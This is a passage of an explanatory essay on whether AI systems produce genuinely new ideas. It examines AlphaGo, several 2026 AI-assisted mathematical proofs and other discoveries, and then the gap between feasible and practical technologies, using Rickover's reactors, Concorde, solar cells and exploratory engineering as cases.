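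AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, shows how this can happen. Its developers first trained a neural network on human games to predict what a strong player would do. The program then improved by playing against itself, and learned to estimate who was winning from any position. During a game, it used both abilities to explore many possible continuations before choosing a move. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game. Its model of human play gave about a one in ten thousand chance that a person would make that move, but AlphaGo chose it because its search favored it. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but the move helped win the game.

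In her 2021 article *Insightful artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Marta Halina judged AlphaGo by the standards psychologists use for creative problem-solving in animals. One sign of it is that an animal works through possible actions in its mind before trying any of them, as the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler thought his chimpanzees did in the stick experiments that Usher drew on. Halina argues that AlphaGo's search is a form of this. She also finds that AlphaGo lacks another sign, the ability to use what it knows in different kinds of task, because it can play only Go.

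Felin and Holweg could fairly reply that Go has fixed rules, so AlphaGo could work out the consequences of any move by computation alone. Nobody in 1900 could do that for a wing, so the Wrights built a wind tunnel. AlphaGo shows only that a system trained on the past can depart from it when the system has another source of evidence. Today's language models have more of the generality Halina found missing, since the same model can work on a proof and on a chemical reaction.

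### Changing the question

Defining creative insight as a new, useful and non-obvious idea means judging the output. Some writers think this standard is too easy for machines to meet and want to judge the process as well. Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, observes that the problem, the available knowledge and the standard of success stay more or less fixed in routine work, and that creative work starts when they don't. Someone notices that something is missing or blocked, decides which part of the situation matters, tries a change and watches what happens. The result may change their view of what the problem was.

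Zeng calls this last step "rescoping" and treats it as the main difference between creativity and routine optimisation. In Zeng's view, a machine that only responds to instructions is mainly a tool for human creativity, however original its output looks. Zeng allows for degrees of creativity, so a machine can do some of the steps and leave others to people.

This definition of creativity excludes too much. Henri Poincaré posed his conjecture about three-dimensional shapes in 1904, and Grigori Perelman proved it a century later. No one concludes that Perelman's proof was routine because somebody else had set the question. Zeng's ten requirements also include ethical limits and a good relationship with people, so the inventor of a nerve agent would not count as creative. Zeng isn't entirely consistent about this, since the paper also warns that a creative machine without such values "may be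 powerful but dangerous".

The account is more useful as a list of tasks that someone has to do. If machines can solve problems but can't notice or restate them, progress will depend on people who can. So when a company credits a discovery to AI, it helps to ask who chose the problem and who had the main idea, as well as whether the result is right.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

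∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure (divided by the density), ν is the fluid's internal friction, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a "blowup", in which the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Real water can't do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations no longer described the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the official statement offers four routes to the prize, and the two for proving a blowup allow an outside force.

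On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a blowup can happen. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls it by far the most important proof that an AI model has found, if it holds up. About 10,000 agents produced the proof. They were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model that worked on their own and sent each other messages. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on September 1 that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set its agents to work on all the open ones. They had the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, having written some 130 billion tokens (fragments of words). At the public price for GPT-6 Astra that Willison uses, that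 much text would cost about $6.5 million, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

The hard part of the proof is finding a flow that blows up while the force f stays smooth. It's easy to write down a flow that blows up and use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too, which proves nothing. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) describes how the proof starts with a flow that is symmetrical around an axis and keeps roughly the same shape as it approaches the blowup. This flow doesn't quite satisfy the equations. Rapidly oscillating pulses cancel part of the mismatch, and the rest fades so quickly as the blowup approaches that a smooth force can account for it.

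Readers of the original proof found it much less clear than that. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the 166 pages could help the field after serious rewriting, but didn't yet teach much. Lei and Ren did some of this rewriting within the month. They added a simpler model of the flow's inner core, called the proof a major advance and claimed no original mathematics of their own. So the proof does contain ideas that people can understand, as the RAND commentary called for, but other mathematicians had to extract them.

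It's harder to argue that the AI came up with the central strategy. Most mathematicians wanted a blowup with no outside force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent the past few years developing a method for building a force that would cause one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used this approach and AI tools to produce a blowup in a frictionless fluid, and released their result the day before OpenAI's announcement. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had taken the same broad approach, which "almost nobody" else was working on.

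Buckmaster had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked whether the model had learned from them. OpenAI said its researchers and agents hadn't seen the pair's work before it was released. At first the company couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times reports that an internal investigation later concluded that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Even if that's right, the agents could have learned the strategy from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. In Arthur's terms, people supplied the base principle, and the AI had new ideas a level or two down, as Watt did with his condenser.

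The rumour may also have helped. Willison compares the situation with computer security, where attackers who hear that a program has a flaw can use agents to look for it. Knowing that somebody has succeeded makes an expensive search much easier to justify. Koza had a similar advantage when he gave his programs goals that human inventors had already reached.

The outside force has also made the result less interesting to some experts. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) studies flows that share key features of OpenAI's construction, under forces that are "analytic", meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Having no force is the simplest case. Howlett reports that the blowup disappears under analytic forces, so OpenAI's method can't be extended to the version without a force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the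 University of Chicago, said that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem isn't. Using an outside force resembles the way a search exploits a gap in its evaluator, except that two mathematicians had found this gap first. Córdoba doesn't see it as a gap, because every real fluid is under some outside force.

The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. An October study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

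### Other long-standing problems

In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many had Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others might contain errors. A large number of correct theorems is weak evidence that any of them contains a new concept, so the famous problems are more informative.

On October 26 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the choices. The task is to decide whether any set of choices meets every condition. Trying them all takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but according to the hypothesis, the number of steps must always grow exponentially in the worst case, at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. If the hypothesis is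 false, then for every such fraction, however small, some method does better. With 100 choices, reducing the exponent from n to n/10 would reduce about 10³⁰ steps to 1,024. A disproof doesn't guarantee savings like this in practice, because a method's fixed overhead can be too large for it ever to be useful.

This result bears directly on Felin and Holweg's argument. Researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true, according to Hindustan Times. A model that followed the balance of opinion in its training text would have assumed so too. If the disproof stands, a language model has overturned an accepted belief using the kind of record that was supposed to limit it to such beliefs. OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could start to work out what it means. OpenAI also released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to point in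 every direction. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI says the new proof covers any number of dimensions.

The company's third announcement that day was about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Part of the Clay problem is to prove that the theory exists, meaning that it makes mathematical sense without approximations. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists confirmed on November 10 that the Lean code proves the right statement. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hadn't shared more widely.

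The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He thought that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. This suggests that the programme had lacked labour, at a level of skill that very few people have. But Perelman also completed somebody else's programme, which Richard Hamilton had begun in the early 1980s, and he needed important new ideas to do it. Following an existing plan doesn't rule out insight, and nobody can tell how much insight the Yang–Mills proof contains without studying the argument.

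The Riemann hypothesis poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. On November 20 Alpöge wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's language model. He released 17 million lines of Lean code, and the next day two organisations that develop and support Lean certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Hindustan Times reports that the written version runs to more than 250,000 pages, that Alpöge hadn't released it, and that no person had read the whole argument. Reading it at two minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take almost three years. The certified proof is very strong evidence that an AI system guided by a person can settle a question that had been open since 1859. It's much weaker evidence that AI has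 formed a new concept, because nobody can yet identify such a concept in the proof or say whether Alpöge or Claude thought of it.

### Chemistry and gravity

The best example of an AI system choosing its own problem comes from chemistry. Inc. Russia reports that Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, a Polish startup, let a system pick a promising research direction instead of giving it an experiment to run. The system combined the Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, a platform that controls Molecule.one's robotic laboratory. It chose a method of joining carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule. The method is useful for making drugs but often takes several separate operations, and the system proposed doing them all in one vessel.

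The system planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and the robots carried them out. Most of the reactions didn't give the desired result. Chemists then found that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped correct the conditions. After 31 days the project had made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative.

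In Zeng's terms, the system noticed an opportunity, intervened and got results back from the world, but people supplied an important part of the diagnosis when it failed. The idea looks like a good combination of known steps. A specialised reagent already exists, which suggests that chemists already wanted to do this and that the advance is a simpler, cheaper way to do it. That can be valuable, though nobody has yet shown that the method works on an industrial scale.

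In a preprint on quantum gravity, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran claims something much closer to a new concept. Physicists don't have an accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and the obvious ways of combining them give infinite answers. His 83-page preprint, published on November 25, proposes a theory of gravity in empty space that he says gives finite answers. It also reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies and a known formula for the entropy of black holes. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that he used about 400 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI paid for the computing.

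Reactions were mixed. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim said the use of AI had introduced problems, and Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, called the work a "publicity stunt". A new theory has to reproduce the known formulas, but doing so is weak evidence that it's right, because rival approaches such as string theory also recover the black hole formula in some cases. If the preprint survived criticism, it would be a very important example of AI helping to form a concept, but so far it's only a proposal.

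| Case | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the main idea | How people checked it | What is disputed or open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Clay posed it; OpenAI set agents on it | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had the strategy; the agents found the construction | Lean, plus mathematicians reading the paper | Credit, possible use of Buckmaster's data, mismatch between code and paper |
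| Exponential time hypothesis | Computer scientists posed it | The model, by OpenAI's account | Experts are studying the released output | What it means in practice |
| Yang–Mills existence | Clay posed it | Balaban had the programme; the model completed it | Lean, plus five physicists who checked the statement | How much of the argument is new |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann posed it; Alpöge took it up | Alpöge and Claude, in unknown shares | Lean, plus two organisations that certified it | The worth of a proof nobody has read in full |
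| One-vessel synthesis | The AI system | The AI system, with corrections from chemists | Laboratory experiments | Whether it works on an industrial scale |
| Quantum gravity | Chandrasekaran | Chandrasekaran and GPT-6 Astra, in unknown shares | Other physicists are reading the preprint | Whether the theory is sound |

### Which sceptical claims survive

A machine's output can contain things its makers didn't know, so Lovelace's objection fails if it means otherwise. Turing's reply was already enough to show this, and nobody at OpenAI knew how to make a Navier–Stokes flow blow up. Language models also do more than repeat or lightly rearrange their training text, which can't have contained a complete proof that nobody had written.

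Felin and Holweg's argument holds in a narrower form. A model can reach conclusions that the existing record makes improbable if it can check them by reasoning, as in Go or mathematics, but an inventor often has to produce the evidence with new equipment. The Molecule.one system used a laboratory that people had built, and it needed help to interpret what went wrong there. Unlike the Wright brothers, it did not have to suspect that published figures were wrong.

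The claim that machines never choose the question has one fairly good counterexample, from Molecule.one. But people decided to let the system choose, and it chose within a field they had equipped it for. Experts had posed all the mathematical problems in the table and already considered them important.

The version of the claim that holds up best is the one about concepts. None of these cases has yet given people a new basic idea that they understand, credit mainly to a machine and use to build other things. Most good scientists never meet this standard either. Boden notes that even great scientists mostly explore existing conceptual spaces, so an AI that could only explore spaces opened by people would still do most of what science and engineering involve. The claim also holds partly because the results are so recent. Most are a few months old or less, and concepts usually take years to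 prove useful.

### Training on text from before a discovery

Developers could test whether AI can form new concepts by training a model only on text from before a famous discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping at 1911 and looking for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would be more decisive than arguing over credit, because everyone agrees that general relativity was new and correct. The model also couldn't have remembered the theory if its training text included nothing later than the cutoff.

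A group at the University of Zurich has built models of the right kind, though for historians to use. The family is called Ranke-4B, and its versions learned from text that stops at various years from 1913 to 1946. The models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 80 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3, the modern family whose design they share, on about 36 trillion tokens, or 450 times as much. A model as small as Ranke-4B would fail at many things that a competent physics student can do, so its failure to discover relativity would show very little. The scarcity of old text makes the test hard to run fairly. D'Ambrosio and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing a single topic from modern text, but their models were small too.

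Success would also need careful interpretation. A later preface or a wrongly dated scan could give the answer away, and so could a question that supplied the concept, such as whether gravity might be a curvature of space. The 1911 date also makes the test easier, because Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and by 1907 had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. A model that produced thousands of theories, one of them correct, would pass only if it could also identify which one to take seriously.

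The same method could test Felin and Holweg's argument about flight. Researchers could give a model the text available in 1900 and the disappointing results of the Wrights' 1901 glider, and ask what to do next. It would matter more whether the answer flagged the published pressure figure as possibly wrong and proposed a way to measure it again than whether it rated flight as likely.

Unsolved problems allow the test to be run without old text, because nobody has written down the answers. The argument over Buckmaster's drafts shows that answers can still leak, since unpublished work may reach a company's servers before a journal. A good candidate is the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the "mass gap", which requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten believes there is nothing like Balaban's work to start from, and told Mint, "at the risk of possibly sounding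 foolish", that he guesses a solution is pretty far off. If a model found one soon, it would be hard to say that people had supplied the idea.

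## The difference between feasible and practical technologies

A mathematician can stop once someone has checked the proof, but an engineer who has built a working device often still has most of the work to do. AI's success with famous theorems is therefore weak evidence about how soon people would use its ideas for machines.

### What the two words mean

A technology is feasible if known physics allows it and people could build a working version with tools, materials and skills that they already have or could develop without a new scientific discovery. A feasible technology is practical if it works reliably enough, at a low enough cost, for people to choose it over the alternatives.

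A technology can be physically possible without being feasible. No law of physics forbids a spacecraft that travels at half the speed of light, but nobody knows how to build an engine for one. A working prototype is the best evidence that a technology is feasible, but it's poor evidence that the technology is practical, because a prototype may only have to work once, with its builders standing by.

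A technology is a commercial success if its sellers earn more than they spend, which is different from being feasible or practical. The US government gives away the GPS signal, which billions of people use. Nineteenth-century patent medicines made fortunes for their sellers, although most cured nothing.

Whether a technology is practical depends on who wants it and what else they could buy. Suppose a device that captures waste heat from a diesel generator costs $10,000, lasts ten years and saves 1,000 litres of fuel a year. In a city where diesel costs 80 cents a litre, it saves $8,000 over its life, which is less than its price, so it isn't worth buying. At a remote mine, where delivery raises the price of diesel to $2 a litre, it saves $20,000. If the city price rose above $1, the same device would become practical there too.

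Jason Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of technology, calls a technology an invention only if it is practical. He argues that an invention won't happen unless it is technically possible and has a market, meaning that someone can make it at a price others will pay. Early computing machines were too slow to be useful, early threshing machines kept breaking down, and early light bulbs burned out too quickly, so Crawford considers them interesting prototypes rather than true inventions.

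Arthur's definition is looser because it doesn't require an invention to have a buyer. Both usages are fine, but in a headline like "AI has invented a battery", the word "invented" could have either meaning.

Crawford uses his two conditions to decide the date from which to measure an invention's delay. Because flags are so simple, he was once surprised that navies had no flag-based messaging systems until the late 1700s. Then he learned that sailors needed telescopes to make out the flags at a distance. Navies could have made the same flags centuries earlier, but the flags weren't much use until ships carried telescopes.

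### Academic and practical reactors

The classic statement of the difference comes from Hyman Rickover, who led the development of the US Navy's nuclear reactors. In a journal editorial that now circulates as *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (1953), he blamed the conflicting claims officials heard about reactors on a failure to separate the academic from the practical.

He describes an academic reactor as simple, small, cheap, light, quick to build and suitable for almost any purpose. It needs very little development because it mostly uses parts that are already on sale, and it has not yet been built. A practical reactor is large, heavy, complicated, expensive, under construction and behind schedule. It needs "an immense amount of development on apparently trivial items", especially corrosion. The lists are funny partly because they could describe the same reactor a few years apart.

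Rickover gave the example of a typical academic design, which had uranium rods in a simple metal casing, sitting in pressurised water at 600 °F (about 315 °C). It was supposed to produce at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat from each ton of fuel, but no fuel element of this type had got past 4,000. After eight years of work, engineers still didn't have a casing that performed well in water at only 200 °F (93 °C). At 600 °F, any uranium that touched the water would react violently.

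Whoever built the reactor had to solve these problems, which designers working only on paper could dismiss as "mere technical details". Rickover also thought officials heard from the academic designers more often, because they had more time to give talks and spoke with more confidence.

N. Touran, who republished Rickover's memo in 2022, notes that reactors now get more than 60,000 megawatt-days from a ton of uranium fuel in hot, pressurised water, six times the figure in Rickover's example of an academic design. The academic designers were right that such performance was possible, but nobody could deliver it in 1953, as Rickover said, and an official who had to order a reactor that year needed to know that.

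By "practical", Rickover mostly meant that somebody was building the thing and had run into its problems. People may still not want it once it is finished. The United States was then spending heavily on a reactor that fitted his second list very well but never became practical in the sense defined above.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The reactor was meant to power a bomber. Fuel limits how far and how long an aircraft can fly, and a reactor would have removed that limit. In General Electric's design, a compressor forced air through the reactor, which heated it, and the hot air drove a turbine and shot out of the back. Pratt & Whitney's design used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the engine.

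In 1948 a review led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged that a nuclear aircraft was feasible and would take 15 to 20 years and $2 billion, according to *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the project. Work began in 1946 and continued until the government cancelled it in March 1961. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending, put the total cost at about $1,040 million. By the end, engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but no aircraft had flown on nuclear power, and nobody had built a prototype.

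The review may still have been right about feasibility. The programme ended 13 years after the review, with about half the predicted money spent. If it had continued, the aircraft might have flown on time.

The auditors put much of the blame on management. The programme's goals kept switching between doing research and building a usable weapon, and contractors built about $17 million worth of facilities that engineers hardly used, or never used for their intended purpose. In 1953 a sceptical defence secretary, Charles Wilson, cancelled test flights that the Air Force had planned for 1956, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *History in Two*.

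But the goals kept changing because the Air Force had started work on ballistic missiles at about the same time as the nuclear aircraft, and conventional aircraft improved a great deal over the same years. GAO concluded that these developments were why the importance of the nuclear aircraft rose and fell so much. The Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for the reactors, warned that it would be deplorable to develop a reactor capable of sustained flight and then find that nobody required one. Better managers might have got the aircraft into the air, but missiles would still have done much of its job without a crew.

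### Concorde

Concorde is a clearer case because nobody doubts that it worked. It carried paying passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003.

When Britain approved the project in 1962, its government expected to spend between £75 million and £85 million. Hansard (1985), the official record of the British Parliament, gives the final British development cost as £574 million. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation, which accounts for part of the difference. Hansard (1981) gives the combined British and French development cost as £1,126 million.

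The planners had also expected many more customers. An early British report forecast a market for 500 long-range supersonic airliners by 1970, according to an account from San José State University. British Airways and Air France bought nine Concordes. The British and French governments built five more that no airline would buy, and gave them to the same two airlines for a token pound or franc.

Development cost about £80 million for each of the 14 Concordes that entered airline service. If the manufacturers had sold 500, it would have cost about £2.3 million per aircraft. Building them also lost money. *Concorde History* (Scott, Yoon and colleagues, 2004) puts the total cost of building the 16 production aircraft at £654 million, or about £41 million each, while the airlines paid about £23 million for each of the nine they bought. A longer production run would probably have made each aircraft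 cheaper to build, but the manufacturers didn't get enough orders for one.

After 1962, most countries banned supersonic flight over their territory because of the sonic boom, so Concorde could fly at supersonic speed only over the sea. Oil became much more expensive in the 1970s, and Concorde used about four times as much fuel per passenger as a modern airliner. It had only about 100 seats. British Airways estimated that 2.5 million people flew on Concorde in about 50,000 flights, which is about 50 passengers a flight.

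The airlines eventually made an operating profit. They gave up on supersonic travel for everyone and sold it to celebrities and executives, some of whom paid as much as $10,000 one way. British Airways shared its early surpluses with the government, whose share came to £7.2 million by March 1984 (Hansard, 1984). A minister later confirmed that none of the operating revenue had gone directly towards development costs (Hansard, 1986).

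Concorde was practical for a banker in a hurry and for an airline that didn't have to pay for its development, but never for most travellers, and it was a terrible product for its makers. It also shows that Crawford's market condition needs care, because two governments can keep an aircraft going for decades without a market that would cover its costs.

### The solar cell

The silicon solar cell is a feasible technology that became practical. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, presented the first usable one in April 1954. It turned 6 percent of the energy in sunlight into electricity. *First silicon solar cell celebrates 70th birthday* (pv magazine, 2024) reports that cells now reach around 25 percent, close to the physical limit for silicon.

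The price changed far more. The figures in this table come from Our World in Data's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* and are adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Price of one watt of solar capacity (2019 dollars) | Uses at around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | $1,865 | Satellites, from 1958 |
| 1976 | $106 | Lighthouses, remote railway crossings, refrigerators for vaccines |
| 2019 | $0.38 | Rooftops and large power plants |

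At the 1956 price of $1,865 per watt, one modern rooftop panel of 320 watts would have cost almost $600,000. But some customers needed very little power and had no good alternative. The American satellite Vanguard 1, launched in 1958, had six solar cells that together supplied one watt. IEEE Spectrum's *Photovoltaics in Satellites* notes that one of its two transmitters ran on mercury batteries, which failed after three months, while the solar cells kept the other going until 1964. Nobody could change the batteries in orbit, and $1,865 was very little compared with the cost of a rocket.

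From 1976, the price of solar panels fell by about 20 percent each time the world's total installed capacity doubled. Three doublings roughly halved the price, and ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in capacity, cut it to about a tenth.

The price per watt of solar panels fell by a factor of about 4,900 between 1956 and 2019, and better cells explain only a small part of that fall. Raising cell efficiency from 6 to 25 percent gives about four times as much power from the same area, so the remaining factor of about 1,200 must have come from making each square metre of panel more cheaply. Our World in Data attributes the fall to many small improvements, including larger factories, better ways to process silicon, longer-lasting panels, and more competition. The technological concept existed in 1954, but it became practical mostly through improvements in manufacturing.

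In 2009 electricity from a new large solar plant cost $359 per megawatt-hour, more than three times as much as electricity from a new coal plant. By 2019 the solar price had fallen by 89 percent, while the coal price had hardly changed. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) put the world average for new solar plants at $44 in 2025, as Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reports. More than 90 percent of the large renewable projects that started up that year produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plants in their markets. The world added over 500 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*. Cost comparisons like these usually leave out the storage or backup that a grid needs after dark, so a cheap solar plant isn't the best choice for every grid.

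Not every impractical technology becomes practical with time. Our World in Data points out that most products, including bicycles and refrigerators, don't keep getting cheaper in this way, and that nuclear power became more expensive in the same ten years. Solar cells also had the advantage over Concorde that people could buy them by the watt, while an airline had to buy a whole aircraft. There were customers at nearly every price as solar cells got cheaper, often with help from government subsidies, and each group of buyers paid for the experience that lowered the price for the next.

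### Exploratory engineering

Some engineers deliberately work on designs that nobody can build yet. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls this exploratory engineering. Early in his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, before he used the term, he designed a solar sail a few kilometres across that the pressure of sunlight would push through space. *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (McCray, 2015) describes how Drexler made small pieces of metal film in a laboratory to support the idea.

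The work resembles the early stage of ordinary design, but according to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, its purpose is to learn what people could make with better tools rather than to develop a product. The engineer describes a device, identifies which means of making it are missing, and uses well-established physics to calculate how it would perform. The design can be clumsy, because it only has to show that future technology could do at least this well. It doesn't imply that anyone should build or would want the device.

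Rockets are the standard example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an argument that they could reach the speeds needed for space travel. It rests on this equation:

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed at which exhaust leaves it, m₀ is its starting mass and m₁ is its mass after burning its fuel. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of roughly 9 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh e² ≈ 7.4 times as much at launch as it does in orbit. That is difficult but not absurd, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre per second, so the ratio would be e⁹ ≈ 8,100, which is hopeless.

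Nobody in 1903 could have built the hydrogen rocket. According to the passage by Drexler in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), people lacked the engineering and metalworking skill to make very large aerospace vehicles. But engineers understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate how strong and heavy a large aluminium structure would be, so they could be confident about orbital flight long before it happened.

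Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) counts Tsiolkovsky as 41 years ahead of the first rocket to reach space. It also cites the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who was about 19 years ahead with communications satellites. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot. Clarke saw that three of them could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. He expected crews to live on board, supplied by regular rockets. He was right about the orbit, but if each satellite had needed a crew, the technology would have become practical much later, if ever.

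Successes are easier to remember than failures, as with the stories of famous inventors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, admits that it picked its examples to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if all the failed attempts were visible.

A sound design for a technology doesn't tell us when it will be built. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's argument that physics allows factories that build things with atomic precision, but says it tells us little about how soon they will arrive. In 2013, he guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and expected the rest to take another one to three centuries. At a steady pace, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years.

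Drexler has sometimes been cautious about this too. Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* quotes him as saying that the time needed to reach these technologies "is unknown". But Hanson found other passages that seemed to assume a sudden arrival. One reader replied that Hanson's estimate of centuries was plausible if people did the work, but that machine intelligence could greatly speed it up.

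### Putting a number on the AI

That reply has since become a common forecast. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, has argued that a huge population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI quotes her as an example of a wider habit of thinking hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how difficult each technology would be to develop.

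Even if physics allows a technology and AI will soon be extremely capable, the technology may not be in use soon. Physics allows both an axe and a nuclear weapon, but the same group of people would need far more time and equipment to make the nuclear weapon. Knowing that an AI is extremely capable doesn't tell us how much time and equipment it would need to make a particular technology.

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a way to fill the gap. A researcher would pick one technology and define it exactly, for example as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The researcher would then state what the AI can do. For example, each AI worker might run on one H100, an AI chip, and be able to replace any person who works remotely. It would also help to state the number of workers, how fast they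 think and what machines they can operate. Finally, the researcher would estimate how long this workforce would need, or what resources it would use up.

This is exploratory engineering with a workforce added. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg had already used the older kind to study self-copying probes, and concluded that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Epoch AI knows of only one public example of the newer kind, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour. He found that the system's capacity could double in weeks. This result depends heavily on the assumed robot labour, but readers can at least see that assumption and change it.

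Epoch AI argues that considering a weaker workforce can give a useful lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, even if nobody can predict its actions any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. But if the human-level AIs would fail, the smarter ones might still succeed. People would then have to argue about which extra ability would make the difference, which would still be more useful than arguing about whether AI will be "very capable".

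The proposal is to estimate how long a technology would take to develop, but even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether anyone would choose to use it. Epoch AI doesn't discuss this limit. A large AI workforce would also improve the alternatives. With a million tireless engineers in 1946, the United States might have had a nuclear bomber by 1950, but it could also have had long-range missiles by then.

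## What limits practical design, and what more intelligence can change

Whether a million extra engineers would finish a nuclear bomber sooner depends on what is delaying it. More or better thinking may help if nobody can work out the best shape for a part, but it probably won't if everyone is waiting to see whether a fuel casing corrodes. Greater intelligence affects these obstacles differently, but forecasts of what superhuman AI could build often lump them together as "difficulty".

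### Problems too big to solve exactly

Many design problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Suppose an engineer wants the shortest route for a machine that drills 20 holes in a circuit board and returns to the first. There are 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checked a billion routes every second would need almost two years to check them all. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could check every route for only 22 holes, because the 21st hole multiplies the number of routes by 20 and the 22nd multiplies it by 21.

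Computer scientists call this the travelling salesman problem. They know no method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time, and the same is true of many problems in chip layout and scheduling. The writer Ramez Naam cites this kind of difficulty to argue that AI won't suddenly far surpass people. One of his examples is simulating molecules, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. If the work doubles with each particle added, a trillion times the computing power is enough for only about 40 more particles, since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. A far cleverer AI would reach the same limit as people, but slightly later.

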